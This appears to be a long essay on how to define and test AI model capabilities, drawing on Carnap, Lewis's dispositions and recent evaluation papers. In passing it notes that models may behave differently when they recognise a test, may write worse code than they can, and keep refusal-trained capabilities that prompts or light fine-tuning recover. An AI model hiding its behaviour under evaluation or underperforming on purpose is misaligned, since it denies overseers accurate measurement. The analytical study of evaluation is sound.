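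The two sentences imply nothing else about the results. If no model passes one test and fails another, we can make both sentences true by applying "C" to every model that passed a test, denying it to every model that failed one, and deciding the untested models however we like.

Carnap's example was the strength of an electric current. Physicists can measure it by the heat in the wire, by how far a magnetic needle turns, or by the amount of silver or hydrogen that the current separates out of a liquid. These four methods imply six claims of agreement between pairs of methods, such as that a certain turn of the needle goes with a certain amount of silver per minute. Each claim could have turned out false. But the claims concern only cases where people use both methods. If evaluators replace one benchmark with another without running any model on both, they may keep using the same word for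 years without ever checking their assumption that the two benchmarks agree.

### Twelve models that split

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator gives 100 models two tests of addition. The first presents sums in digits ("23 + 34") and the second in words ("twenty-three plus thirty-four"). A model passes a test if it gets at least 95 percent right. The evaluator has adopted a bilateral reduction sentence for each test.

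| | Passes in words | Fails in words |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in digits | 70 | 9 |
| Fails in digits | 3 | 18 |

Twelve models pass one test and fail the other. For each of them, one sentence implies that the model can add and the other implies that it can't. If the results are right, at least one of the sentences is false. But the results may be wrong, so the evaluator should first check whether the software misread some of the answers. Carnap remarked in 1934 that scientists can respond to a failed prediction either by changing the theory or by rejecting the report of the observation (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

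The simplest repair is to drop one of the tests. If the evaluator keeps only the digits test, 79 models count as able to add, and if only the words test, 73 do. This removes the contradiction, but it also removes the factual claim, because results from the remaining test cannot contradict the definition based on it. Any model that took only the dropped test also becomes undetermined again. The results do not show which test to drop, so the evaluator needs some other reason to choose, such as the engineers' review that led OpenAI to give up SWE-bench Verified.

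Another repair is to restrict when a test counts. Perhaps some models add well but cannot read number words. The evaluator could ask each model to write "thirty-four" and similar words in digits, and count the word test only for models that do this correctly. If eight of the nine models that passed only in digits fail this check, the word test no longer applies to them, leaving four splits. This correction is sensible because the check doesn't depend on whether a model can add. But each restriction leaves fewer models for which both tests count, so the two sentences exclude less. If the evaluator counted the word test only where it agreed with the digit test, the sentences would exclude nothing. A restriction chosen after seeing the splits also needs a trial on new models, because with enough possible restrictions, one will probably fit the old results by chance.

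The evaluator could instead make the link between capability and test probabilistic. Suppose that a model that can add passes each test with a probability of 95 percent, that a model that can't add fails each with the same probability, and that the two results are otherwise independent. The chance of a split, where a model passes one test and fails the other, is then 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5 percent. The evaluator should expect nine or ten splits among 100 models, and twelve would not be unusual. Carnap later allowed probabilistic links. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gave an example with a probability of 0.8 and thought such links were especially important in psychology.

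The drawback is that no single result settles whether a model can add. A split gives no information about this, because under these assumptions it is just as likely if the model can add as if it cannot. An evaluator who chose the error rate after seeing the results could also account for any share of splits up to half. A rate of 6.4 percent, for example, would predict twelve splits. The rate therefore needs independent evidence. Repeating each test on the same models would show how much the results vary by chance, but it would not reveal a lasting weakness, such as trouble with number words.

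### Definition or law?

The two sentences don't themselves show which one is the definition. If the evaluator had used the digit test for a year before adding the word test, it would be natural to say that the digit test defines "can add" and that the sentence about the word test is an empirical law, which the twelve splits refute. If the word test had come first, the same reasoning would reverse these roles. But the two sentences, and what they imply about the 100 models, would be the same either way.

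Carnap's method of separating fact from convention does not depend on this history. He asked what the whole set of reduction sentences implies in the language as it was before the new word came in, and called this the set's representative sentence. For the two addition tests, the representative sentence is that any model given both tests either passes both or fails both. A set implies a claim about the world if its representative sentence could be false, but is only a decision about how to use a word if that sentence is a truth of logic, as it is with a single bilateral sentence.

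While the digit test is the only test, its reduction sentence is analytic, meaning that it is true because of how people have decided to use the words. Once the evaluator adds a second test, the word test, the representative sentence becomes factual, and by Carnap's criterion neither reduction sentence is analytic any longer, even though the wording of the first has not changed. So there may be no answer to whether a particular benchmark is part of what "can write software" means or only evidence for it. People can still determine what the benchmarks jointly imply about results, and observations can refute those implications.

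The American philosopher W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that statements about the world are tested against experience together rather than one by one, and he took this as an objection to Carnap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the objection doesn't apply to Carnap's later work, because Carnap had already written in 1934 that a test applies "not to a single hypothesis but to the whole system of physics". The twelve models are a small example of testing statements together. Their results show that the two sentences can't both be true, but the evaluator needs other reasons to decide which to change.

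### Chains of reduction sentences

Carnap also wanted reduction sentences to help keep metaphysics out of science. A scientist can use observable terms to introduce one word, then use that word to introduce another, forming what Carnap called an introductive chain. He proved that every word introduced by a chain that starts from observable terms is confirmable, in a technical sense he defined. A language in which every word is introduced this way would therefore seem to exclude meaningless words.

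Lutz shows that it has plenty. His counterexample needs only two steps, and it works for the "mathematical soul" that slipped through Ayer's criterion. Suppose that somebody lays down these two sentences:

If a model undergoes the addition test, it can add if and only if it passes.

If a model does not undergo the addition test, it has a mathematical soul if and only if it can add.

Both are proper bilateral reduction sentences, and the chain begins with observable terms. But the second sentence doesn't determine whether a tested model has a soul. For an untested model, it makes having a soul depend on being able to add, which the first sentence leaves undetermined. So no test result is evidence about whether any model has a mathematical soul. We could assign souls to models at random, and the two sentences would still be consistent with every result.

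A more realistic chain of definitions could fail in the same way. Suppose a company defines "can program" by a test that it runs only on released models, and says that an unreleased model is "ready to do research" if and only if it can program. These definitions give the company no way to tell whether an unreleased model is ready to do research, because it never runs the programming test on one, even though both phrases seem to be defined by a test. To avoid this, the company would need either a condition under which both definitions apply to the same model, or a law that connects released models with unreleased ones.

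Carnap's proof doesn't prevent such cases because his sense of "confirmable" is too broad. He counted a sentence as confirmable if it has infinitely many independent observable consequences, and he let confirmation pass in steps from one sentence to another. Lutz uses the sentence "It will always be cold everywhere", which has infinitely many such consequences, one for each place and time. "It will always be cold everywhere, and this model has a mathematical soul" has the same consequences, so it is confirmable too. But the part about the soul follows from the whole, so by Carnap's rules it is also confirmable, and the same argument works for any sentence. Carnap tightened the rule for a 1950 reprint, and the new rule blocks this argument, but Lutz gives another that defeats it.

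Even without chains, the words in a sentence are a poor guide to whether it has empirical content. Lutz constructs sentences that no observation could establish or refute, even though every term in them has a reduction pair. He also constructs sentences that can be translated into purely observational language, even though their terms have no reduction pairs. He concludes that being introducible by a chain is "close to trivial" as a criterion of empirical significance.

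Lutz's verdict applies only to this criterion. He regards reduction sentences as important in their own right, because in many cases where nobody can give a full definition, a sufficient condition and a different necessary condition are enough. Definitions that apply only under a condition are common in the sciences and even in mathematics, where people define continuity for functions but not for objects in general. He also thinks that criteria for whole sentences, such as falsifiability, are usable. An evaluator can therefore use a reduction sentence to say what "can add" means for tested models. But the existence of a test doesn't prove that every claim containing those words has content, so the evaluator still needs to check what each claim excludes.

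### Models that nobody has tested

Other critics thought Carnap had not gone far enough. Hempel argued in 1954 that once philosophers accept that a word can have a partial meaning, they have no reason to insist on reduction sentences. Several terms might get their meaning together from any consistent set of sentences that connects them with observation. For instance, "can plan" and "can write code" might have no separate tests, but a theory containing both might imply how well a model will do on a large software project. Carnap came to agree that reduction sentences were too narrow for much of science. In a 1956 passage quoted by Lutz, he admitted that the connection between observation terms and theoretical terms is much weaker than he had supposed, and he went on to develop a different account of theoretical terms.

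Carnap still thought that dispositions were more closely connected to tests than theoretical terms were. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a single observation of a thing failing to dissolve in water can count directly against the claim that it is soluble. The typical theoretical terms of physics have no test condition and response this simple. "Can add two-digit numbers" has a simple test, like "soluble", but "can do research" looks more like a theoretical term, because there is no short list of conditions under which a system that can do research must produce a particular result. Reduction sentences therefore suit narrow capabilities best, and an evaluator who writes one for a broad capability will probably have to revise it often.

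The more serious objection concerns the cases that a reduction sentence leaves undetermined. Carnap held that the word has no meaning in these cases until somebody adds a law that covers them, not just that people don't know whether it applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers found this deeply problematic, and that some kept looking for a full definition in an extensional language, where the truth of a compound sentence depends only on what its words actually apply to. By the late 1950s, many had accepted that no such definition was possible. The encyclopedia cites Arthur Pap, among others, for this conclusion.

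Carnap's partial definitions give a term meaning only for things under test, and people understandably want more. Somebody who puts a lump of sugar into tea believes it was already soluble in the packet, and so expects it to dissolve. An evaluator likewise runs a test to find out whether a model can already do something, and there would be nothing to find out if "can" had no meaning for the model before the test began.

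Carnap has a partial answer, since his law about substances covers any lump of sugar and a similar law about model weights covers any copy of a tested model. The problem remains for new substances and new kinds of model. Developers often need to know what a new model can do before they decide whether it is safe to test at all, and at that point the word does not yet apply to it. To say that an untested model can do something, people seem to need a stronger "if" than the logician's, as in "the model *would* pass if it underwent the test". Carnap did not consider this option in *Testability and Meaning*, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by 1956 he allowed that somebody might define dispositions using "logical and causal modalities", which are notions of what must or could happen.

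## What a model would do if it tried

Nobody ever put Carnap's burnt match into water, but people readily say that it would not have dissolved if somebody had. This sentence is a counterfactual conditional, and it isn't true merely because its "if" part is false. To evaluate such a sentence, philosophers commonly consider the situation closest to the actual one in which the "if" part holds, and ask whether the rest holds there too. In the closest situation for the match, everything is the same except that somebody dropped the match into water before it burnt. Wood behaves the same way there, so the match doesn't dissolve and counts as insoluble. Likewise, whether a deleted model would have passed an addition test depends on its weights, not on the fact that nobody tested it.

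Nobody can observe the imagined situation, so the evidence must still come from tests on similar things, such as other pieces of wood. But the counterfactual account gives "soluble" a meaning for the match without the law about wood that Carnap needed. The law only helps people find out whether the match is soluble.

In *Finkish Dispositions*, David Lewis (1997) describes what he calls the simple conditional analysis, which holds that a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if and only if it would respond that way if it underwent the stimulus. Hájek's example in *Minkish dispositions* is a wire that is disposed at noon to conduct current when a conductor touches it. On the simple analysis, this means that the wire would conduct current if a conductor touched it at noon.

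For abilities, trying takes the place of the stimulus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), the best-known version is that someone has the ability to do a thing if and only if they would do it if they tried. This explains ability without mentioning it, whereas "they could do it if they tried" would not, because "could" seems to bring ability back in. *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) recounts that G. E. Moore offered a version with "chose" in 1912. Critics replied that people do some things without choosing to, and sometimes fail to do things they have chosen to do and are able to do. By the 1960s many defenders of the analysis preferred "tried".

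The analysis allows for abilities that nobody is using. The encyclopedia's example is a trained tennis player miles from any court with no racquet. She has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability, which she would have at the service line with a racquet and ball. Similarly, a switched-off model still has the general ability to add.

### Masks and finks

A lethal dose of poison may not kill someone who has also taken the antidote. Philosophers call the antidote a mask, because it keeps a disposition from showing without removing it. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) describes a mask for language models. Companies often run filters that stop undesirable outputs from reaching the user. If a filter worked perfectly, nobody could get hate speech out of the whole system, but the model behind the filter could still write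 it.

A fink changes the disposition itself. C. B. Martin's (1994) example is the electro-fink, a machine attached to a dead wire that makes the wire live as soon as a conductor touches it. The simple analysis counts the untouched wire as live, because it would conduct current if a conductor touched it, but the wire is dead. On its reverse cycle, the machine makes a live wire dead at the first touch, so the untouched wire is live but would not conduct if touched. As Schrenk puts it in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* (2010), the two cases show that the conditional is neither sufficient nor necessary for the disposition.

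Some philosophers doubted that anything could react instantly, but Lewis replied that a fink doesn't need to. If the response in question is a current that flows long enough to electrocute somebody, an ordinary fast circuit breaker is a reverse fink, because it cuts the current before then.

Software around a language model could act as a fink too. For example, a service might load different weights whenever a question contains a plus sign. The original weights could be very bad at addition, but a tester would still get the right answer to every sum. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so their results may not show how they behave otherwise.

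### Lewis's repair

Martin warned that adding "other things being equal" to rescue the simple analysis makes it circular, because the things that have to stay equal are the wire's dispositions. The phrase "suitable conditions" can make a definition of "can add" circular in the same way.

Lewis's solution is to hold fixed a property that people can describe without mentioning dispositions. He assumes that every disposition has a causal basis, a property that joins with the stimulus to cause the response. On his reformed analysis, a thing has the disposition if it now has some intrinsic property B that would, together with the stimulus, cause the response if the thing underwent the stimulus and kept B for long enough. An intrinsic property belongs to the thing itself and not to its surroundings, so an exact duplicate would have it too.

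Lewis imagines a sorcerer who will magically harden a fragile glass as soon as anything strikes it. The glass would not break if struck, but it is an exact duplicate of ordinary fragile glasses from the same production line. Lewis's analysis correctly counts it as fragile, because if it were struck and kept its present structure, the blow and the structure would cause it to break. The dead wire fails his condition because the current would come from a property that the wire gains at the first touch. The wire's colour is intrinsic and would stay the same, but it would not cause the current.

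Lewis also required B to be everything the thing itself contributes to the cause. Otherwise, a glass with only half of the properties that make glass fragile would already count as fragile if a blow would give it the other half.

He considered a simpler rule, holding fixed the whole intrinsic character of the glass, but this fixes too much, because a glass that can't bend, compress or vibrate can't break. The simpler rule works better for language models, because a model can answer a sum without any change to its weights. The condition "It would answer correctly if asked, with the weights it has now" specifies what must stay fixed without mentioning an ability. It also gives the right result for the service that swaps weights, since the original weights would produce wrong answers.

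The requirement that B be intrinsic matters for models that use tools. Lewis's example is Willie, a weakling and a pacifist, who is dangerous to mess with only because he has a very big brother. Lewis concludes that the disposition to hurt people who bother Willie belongs to the brother. A model that sends every sum to a calculator is like Willie if the evaluator counts the calculator as part of the model's surroundings.

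The repair doesn't help with masks, because an antidote leaves the causal basis of the poison in place. Lewis thought the answer was to describe the stimulus more carefully, so that a poison is a substance disposed to kill anyone who takes it without its antidote. However, *Lewis' Conditional Analysis of Dispositions Revisited and Revised* (2018) argues that *Finkish Dispositions* solves the problem of finks but not that of masks. Gundersen (2017), in *Lewis's revised conditional analysis revisited*, discusses further counterexamples from Bird and Choi involving masks and mimics. Mimics are things that give the response without having the disposition.

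For a model, the careful description might be "if somebody asks it a sum, no filter is in place, it has enough time to answer, and the software reads the answer properly". Evaluators can extend the list as they discover new masks. But if they end it with "and nothing else stops it from using its ability to add", the definition is circular again.

### Reliability, competence and coincidence

Harding and Sharadin apply the conditional approach to language models. They begin with a deliberately naive rule. An evaluator asks the model one question under one set of background conditions, and concludes that the model has the capability if and only if it succeeds. They derive three requirements from the ways this rule fails.

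Under the reliability requirement, more reliable success should be stronger evidence of a capability, other things being equal. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. If there are 100,000 tokens and "57" is one of them, UNIFORM will begin its answer to 23 + 34 correctly about once in 100,000 attempts, but that doesn't mean it can add. How much reliability to require depends on the case. If the capability is producing hate speech, even one success may be cause for concern.

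Other researchers keep reliability separate from capability. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) uses a made-up model that attempts each of ten tasks four times. If the model solves nine of them at least once but none all four times, the paper counts it as able to do those nine, but not reliably. This distinction is useful for comparing pass rates, but it needs a limit on the number of attempts, because with enough of them even UNIFORM would solve every task at least once.

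Harding and Sharadin's second requirement is to distinguish competence, their word for capability, from performance. Better prompts and sampling procedures often raise a model's scores, and we would naturally say that they bring out a capability the model already had. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* instead defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. This definition accounts for reliability, but it makes it hard to credit a model with a capability that the test conditions hide.

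The remaining requirement, non-coincidence, excludes models that succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose a man called Kevin sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. He may have memorised the labels of these particular vases, or he may be sorting worn vases from well-kept ones when the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. In either case, his success isn't evidence that he can detect forgeries. Harding and Sharadin cite an earlier study of BERT, a language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and its performance fell when researchers built examples on which these rules gave wrong answers. Another study found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect.

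Harding and Sharadin think that most evaluators tacitly use a definition that meets the first two requirements but not this one. On that definition, a model can do something if it does it reliably under at least some background conditions. These conditions include the prompting strategy, which may be any procedure for turning a pair of numbers into a prompt. An evaluator's software could therefore work out each sum and put the answer in the prompt, and the model would score 100 percent by copying it.

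### The definition and the perturbation test

To exclude such cases, Harding and Sharadin add a condition about trying. Write S for "the model succeeds on the query" and D for "the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at the task". The two definitions then compare as follows:

Usual definition: there are background conditions in which, reliably across queries, S.

Harding and Sharadin: there are background conditions in which, reliably across queries, if D then S.

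They use "trying" as a convenient label for D, which requires no will or intention. A model "tries" to add when addition explains its outputs better than a rival such as multiplication, random guessing or recitation. The better explanation is the one that better predicts what the model would output if the input were different, so they propose a two-part behavioural test. The output must change when the evaluator changes something relevant to the task, such as one of the numbers, and stay the same when the evaluator changes something irrelevant, such as the wording.

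They run this test on the sum 23 + 34 with three prompts, each of which can produce the answer 57.

| Prompt | Change 23 to 24 | Reword the question | Trying to add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the sum | 58 | 57 | yes |
| Asks for the sum, but orders the model to output 57 whatever the question | 57 | 57 | no |
| Asks for the sum, but orders a random number between 50 and 60 | any number from 50 to 60 | any number from 50 to 60 | no |

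A model told to output 57 will give the same answer even after a relevant change to the question. If it is told to output a random number instead, its answer will usually change even when the change to the question is irrelevant. Suppose it picks evenly among the eleven numbers from 50 to 60. It then has one chance in eleven of giving the same number after the evaluator rewords the question. If the test consists of one relevant change and one rewording, the model would pass about 8 percent of the time. With five rewordings, its chance of passing falls to less than one in 100,000.

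The evaluator can also test the rival explanations. To check whether the model is only repeating a number, Harding and Sharadin would replace the 57 in the order with another number and see whether the output changes to match. The same test detects the software that works out each sum in advance, as long as the evaluator edits the finished prompt. If the evaluator instead enters 24 + 34 and lets the software write a new prompt, the software will change the order to 58, and the model will appear to be adding when it is only copying.

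In their protocol, the evaluator decides what counts as a query and as success, then generates many queries and runs them under several sets of background conditions. The evaluator keeps only the outputs that pass a test, registered in advance, of whether the model was trying. The model has the capability if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the queries where it tries.

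Suppose an evaluator gives a model 200 sums in the bare form "23 + 34". The model treats 120 of them as the start of a page of exercises and writes more exercises. It tries the other 80 and gets 78 right. When the evaluator asks for the same sums in full sentences, the model tries 196 and gets 191 right. The raw score rises from 39 to 95.5 percent, but the success rate among tries is about 97 percent both times. Harding and Sharadin use this distinction between trying and succeeding to explain why different prompts help. Showing the model a few solved examples makes it more likely to try the right task, while asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed when it tries.

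The test of trying has a side effect that they don't discuss. It can discard wrong answers because they are wrong. Suppose a model gets 80 percent of sums right whatever the wording, and its mistakes are random and almost never the same twice. Its answers to the original and the reworded question will match only when both are right, which happens 64 percent of the time. The evaluator keeps about 128 of the 200 outputs, all of them correct, and the model looks like a perfect adder. So does a model that is right only 30 percent of the time, although the evaluator would keep only about 18 outputs. The test keeps mistakes only if the model repeats them, as when it always forgets to carry and answers 52 to 27 + 35.

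The problem comes from applying the test to one output at a time, not from the definition. Someone who looked at all the outputs together might notice that most of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, and conclude that the model was trying to add but doing it badly. Harding and Sharadin allow for this, because they present their test as only one way to decide what best explains an output.

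### Does the test presuppose the capability?

An evaluator must know something about addition to choose relevant changes, which are those that change the right answer. Changing 23 + 34 to 24 + 33 alters both numbers, but the answer is still 57. If this change counted as relevant, a model that adds correctly would fail the sensitivity test. This knowledge is only about sums, so it does not make the definition circular.

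The irrelevant changes carry more risk. A model that adds well but can't read number words may change its answer when the question becomes "twenty-three plus thirty-four". The evaluator might then decide that the change was relevant after all, because a model that can add gave a different answer. That reasoning is circular, because the evaluator assumes the model can add in order to choose the test of whether it can.

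Harding and Sharadin have a partial answer. They consider only changes the model could meet in use, and they want the evaluator to set the test in advance. If customers will type sums in digits, number words don't belong in the test, however the model handles them. They admit that it can be hard to tell whether a change is relevant, and that some capabilities, such as translation, have no irrelevant changes, because any change to the text may call for a different output. The same goes for much of what people mean by "can do research", where only an expert could say which changes to a problem should change the answer.

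Kittle finds a different circularity in analyses of human ability. His example comes from Keith Lehrer's work in the 1960s. Larry has a pathological aversion to red sweets. He would take one if he tried, so the simple analysis implies that he can take one. This is wrong, because he is unable to try. One could add that the person must also be able to try, but Kittle calls this viciously circular. In most such analyses, trying to do something is just acting with that purpose, so asking whether Larry can try repeats the original question about ability.

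Harding and Sharadin avoid this particular circle. They define trying by what best explains an output, and a model can satisfy that definition without being able to do the task. A model that always forgets to carry tries to add 27 and 35, and fails. (A further circle would arise if explaining an output by its goal also required assumptions about what the model believes.)

### A model that hardly ever tries

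On the logician's reading of "if", a model that never tries to add satisfies "if D then S" on every sum, just as the burnt match counted as soluble. A model that recites leaked answers satisfies it too, which is the kind of case Harding and Sharadin wanted to exclude. This reading makes their definition easier to satisfy than the usual one, since any output that makes S true also makes "if D then S" true.

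Their protocol avoids the worst of this by discarding every output where the model doesn't try, so the reciting model gets no credit. They add that the evidence is better the more often the model tries, and that evaluators should be wary when it tries only on a narrow range of queries. But they set no minimum for how often it must try. Suppose a model tries on ten of 1,000 sums and gets all ten right. A model that gets only 75 percent of its attempts right would do the same about 6 percent of the time. The ten may also be the easiest sums.

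It would be better to require a minimum number of tries than a minimum share, because a model that refuses 95 percent of dangerous requests and handles the rest expertly clearly has the capability. The tries should cover the whole range of the task, however many requests it takes to collect them.

The remaining case is a model that never tries. Companies often train models on human judgements of their answers, partly to stop them from producing harmful text. Harding and Sharadin think that this usually leaves the capability in place and only makes the model try less often. They point out that a little further training undoes the effect and that suitable prompts get round it. But they also imagine training so effective that no prompt makes the model try to write hate speech. Most people would say that this model has lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried.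 Harding and Sharadin are not sure that this conditional has a definite truth value, because their notion of trying is so thin.

As a possible amendment, they borrow an idea from the philosophers Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan. Somebody can do a thing if there is a "practically available" action that, if they tried it, would result in their doing the thing. For people, an action is available if they could reasonably decide in favour of it. Kittle objects that if Larry didn't know about his phobia, he could decide in favour of taking a red sweet and still be unable to try. Kittle also argues that if availability doesn't fully capture being able to try, counterexamples like Larry will return, and if it does, availability can serve as the whole account of ability and the conditional is unnecessary.

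For language models, Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring availability by the probability of the texts that would count as performing the action. Kittle's point about Larry doesn't apply to this version, because the probability doesn't depend on what anyone could decide. His dilemma is also weaker here, since a model may be quite likely to attempt a sum and unlikely to get it right. But evaluators would have to choose a threshold. UNIFORM gives every short text some probability, so if any probability above zero were enough, every action would be available to it.

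Harding and Sharadin recommend reporting how often a model tries separately from how well it does when it tries, which makes sense whatever the threshold. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) draws a related distinction between capabilities and propensities, which are systematic tendencies towards some behaviour. According to that paper, more of a capability always helps performance, but too much or too little of a propensity can harm it.

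### Capabilities that never differ in behaviour

A program with a stored table of all 8,100 two-digit sums would pass any test of two-digit addition. Harding and Sharadin's remarks about Kevin suggest that it really can add two-digit numbers, since they say it would be fair to call him able to detect forgeries if he had memorised every Ming vase. The table program differs from one that adds by carrying digits, but only on longer sums such as 123 + 234. An evaluator who cares about the difference can include longer sums in the test.

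Memorising part of the range can be enough for a particular job. Kevin might work for an auctioneer who only shows him vases he has seen before. Harding and Sharadin would say he has the ability in that environment, though not in general, and they say the same of a model that is never given a question from outside its training data.

Harding and Sharadin concede that their behavioural test can't separate two capabilities that produce the same behaviour under all background conditions. Their example is "genuine" understanding of language and sensitivity to which words occur together. If the two never differed in behaviour, the claim that a model has one and not the other would rule out no possible output. The claim could have empirical content only if it implied something about the model's internal states, and Harding and Sharadin think evaluators may have to look there.

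### Saying that a model cannot

Harding and Sharadin define a model as having a capability if some set of background conditions brings it out, so no number of failures can rule the capability out. Yet in their protocol, the evaluator tries several sets and concludes that the model lacks the capability if none works. In practice, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), it is particularly hard to make sure a capability is absent because success depends so much on the choice of examples and on how people instruct the model.

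A narrower claim is easier to test. Harding and Sharadin point out that people who use a model through a company's web application can usually vary only the prompt, because the company fixes everything else. The claim "No user of this application can get the model to do it" still covers countless prompts, but one working prompt would refute it.

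## What can be elicited from a model

Evaluators who look for dangerous capabilities test more than a model's behavior in ordinary use, because after its release somebody may find a better prompt, connect it to tools or train it further. Evaluators try these methods first, which they call elicitation. Many of them say a model has a capability if some permitted method brings it out, but it is hard to decide which methods to permit. Putting the answer in the prompt shouldn't count, and neither should teaching the model a skill it lacked.

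### The Codex definition

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave an early version of this definition in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer programs. In an appendix on alignment, they count a model as capable of a task if it has the "(possibly latent) capacity" to perform it. "Capacity" is no clearer than "capable", so the definition depends mainly on the sufficient conditions they add. One is that people can make the model perform the task by prompting, by fine-tuning it (training it further) on far less data than its original training, by "model surgery", or by some other technique that "harnesses capabilities latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities".

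That last clause assumes what it should help to define. Suppose a model gets none of 200 sums right, then gets 195 right after fine-tuning on 500 solved sums. One evaluator thinks the training brought out a latent ability to add, and another thinks it taught the model to add. They agree about every score, but to apply the clause they would have to know whether the model could add before the training, which is what they wanted to find out.

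Deleting the clause leaves a list on which light fine-tuning always counts, so a model that learns quickly gets credit for things it hasn't learned yet. For example, somebody could invent an operation, such as a ★ b = 2a + b, and fine-tune a model on 50 examples. If the model learned the operation from those examples, it would count as having been capable of it before the fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues had the narrower aim of showing that Codex sometimes writes worse code than it could. They put three solved examples before each programming problem. Codex did worse when the solutions contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, and the gap was wider for larger models. Its results after correct examples showed that it was capable of better, and the circular clause doesn't affect this step because it uses only prompting. But their argument also required Codex to be capable of telling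 when a user wants correct code. They assumed, without testing it, that Codex could easily be fine-tuned to detect an instruction to write correct code.

Their other sufficient condition is that the model can do a second task that we know it could solve only by performing the first. This need not be circular, because prompting may be enough to show that the model can do the second task. But it is hard to know that one task requires the other. Even if a model reliably totals shopping bills, its outputs alone can't show that it does so by adding two-digit numbers, because it might process the whole bill in some way that never produces the sum of two prices.

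### Eliciting or teaching

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, try to distinguish eliciting a capability from creating one without using the word "latent". They ask which behaviours a model can practically produce on a finite budget of sampling, search and training. Training elicits a capability if it only makes these behaviours more frequent, and creates one if it makes further behaviours practical on that budget. The budget is essential because a language model, like UNIFORM, could produce almost anything with unlimited attempts.

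Their analysis implies that elicitation alone can transform a score. In one common kind of training, developers reward good outputs and penalise the model for moving away from its original probabilities. Write p₀(y) for the original probability of an output y, R(y) for its reward and β for the strength of the penalty. The best compromise gives y a new probability proportional to:

p₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

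Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem once in 1,000 attempts. The right answer earns a reward of 1, any other answer earns 0, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of the right answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the model now gives it 96 percent of the time. If the model had started at one in a billion, the same training would only have raised it to about one in 45,000. So a rise from 0.1 to 96 percent doesn't show that the training created a new ability.

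Li and Liu's argument is theoretical and reports no measurements, but the Codex results show how much a model's score can depend on the budget, in this case the number of attempts. Chen and colleagues wrote 164 programming problems, each with tests that a correct program must pass. Codex solved 28.8 percent of them with one attempt per problem, and 70.2 percent when it had 100 attempts per problem and only one had to pass. Codex-S, a version with further fine-tuning, solved 37.7 percent with one attempt and 77.5 percent with 100.

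With a budget of 100 attempts, the gain on single attempts looks like elicitation, since Codex could already solve far more than 37.7 percent of the problems within that budget. The rise from 70.2 to 77.5 percent, about 12 problems, looks more like a new capability. But on one of the problems printed in the paper, Codex had only a 0.005 probability of success per attempt. It would solve that problem about 39 percent of the time within 100 attempts and about 99 percent within 1,000. The same fine-tuning could therefore count as teaching on the smaller budget and as elicitation on the larger one. Li and Liu accept this, since they hold that what is within reach depends on the original model, the sampling method, the signal used to judge the outputs and the computing budget. They don't claim there is a single correct way to estimate it.

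The signal matters because somebody has to pick out the program that works. The 77.5 percent figure assumes that the evaluator runs the tests on all 100 programs. When Chen and colleagues instead chose, for each problem, the program to which Codex-S gave the highest average probability, the chosen programs solved 44.5 percent of the problems. Whether it is fair to count the tests as part of the method depends on who will use the model. A hacker who can see whether an attack worked, for example, already has such a signal.

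These models are long obsolete, but newer ones are still sensitive to their settings. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure instead how much a model absorbs from the training data. Before the model learns from each example, they record how improbable it found the right answer. An answer with probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so one that the model expected costs little and a surprising one costs a lot. Write ℓᵢ for the cost of example i, n for the number of examples and L for the average cost of a fresh example to the finished model. The excess description length is then:

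EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Suppose two models are trained on addition. Both start by spreading their guesses evenly over 128 possible answers, a loss of 7 bits per sum, and both end at 0.1 bits. For simplicity, suppose also that the first improves all at once after ten examples and the second all at once after 2,000. The two models have the same score as each other before training and again after it, but the first has absorbed 69 bits and the second 13,800. It is natural to say that training elicited addition from the first model and taught it to the second. A test before training could not have distinguished them, and Donoway and colleagues stress that a latent capability may look just like an absent one.

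The measure is not circular, but it doesn't specify the number of bits at which elicitation becomes teaching. The result also depends on the training algorithm, and some of the early bits may reflect the format of the answers rather than the skill. A single example can sometimes remove a great deal of uncertainty about a rule, so the first model's low figure may mean that it learned to add quickly rather than that it could already add.

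### Caps, budgets and controls

The simplest way to avoid the circularity is to cap the amount of fine-tuning, whether or not it draws on a latent ability. Chen and colleagues' phrase "much smaller" suggests a cap relative to the original training, but such a cap allows more fine-tuning as models grow. For a model trained on ten trillion tokens, a one percent cap would allow 100 billion, as many as Codex's entire training on code used. Without that training, GPT models of comparable size solved almost none of the 164 problems. An absolute cap avoids this, but there is no obvious number of examples to choose.

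Evaluators could also make the budget part of the claim: "This model can add, given 500 training examples, 100 attempts per sum and a week of an engineer's time." That claim isn't circular, and failure within the budget would count against it. The drawback is that a model then has a different capability for every budget, much as Bridgman had a different concept of length for every measuring procedure. But budgets, unlike Bridgman's procedures, can often be ranked from smaller to larger. People with 1,000 attempts can get everything from a model that they could get with 100, so an evaluator can plot success against budget and let readers choose the budget that concerns them.

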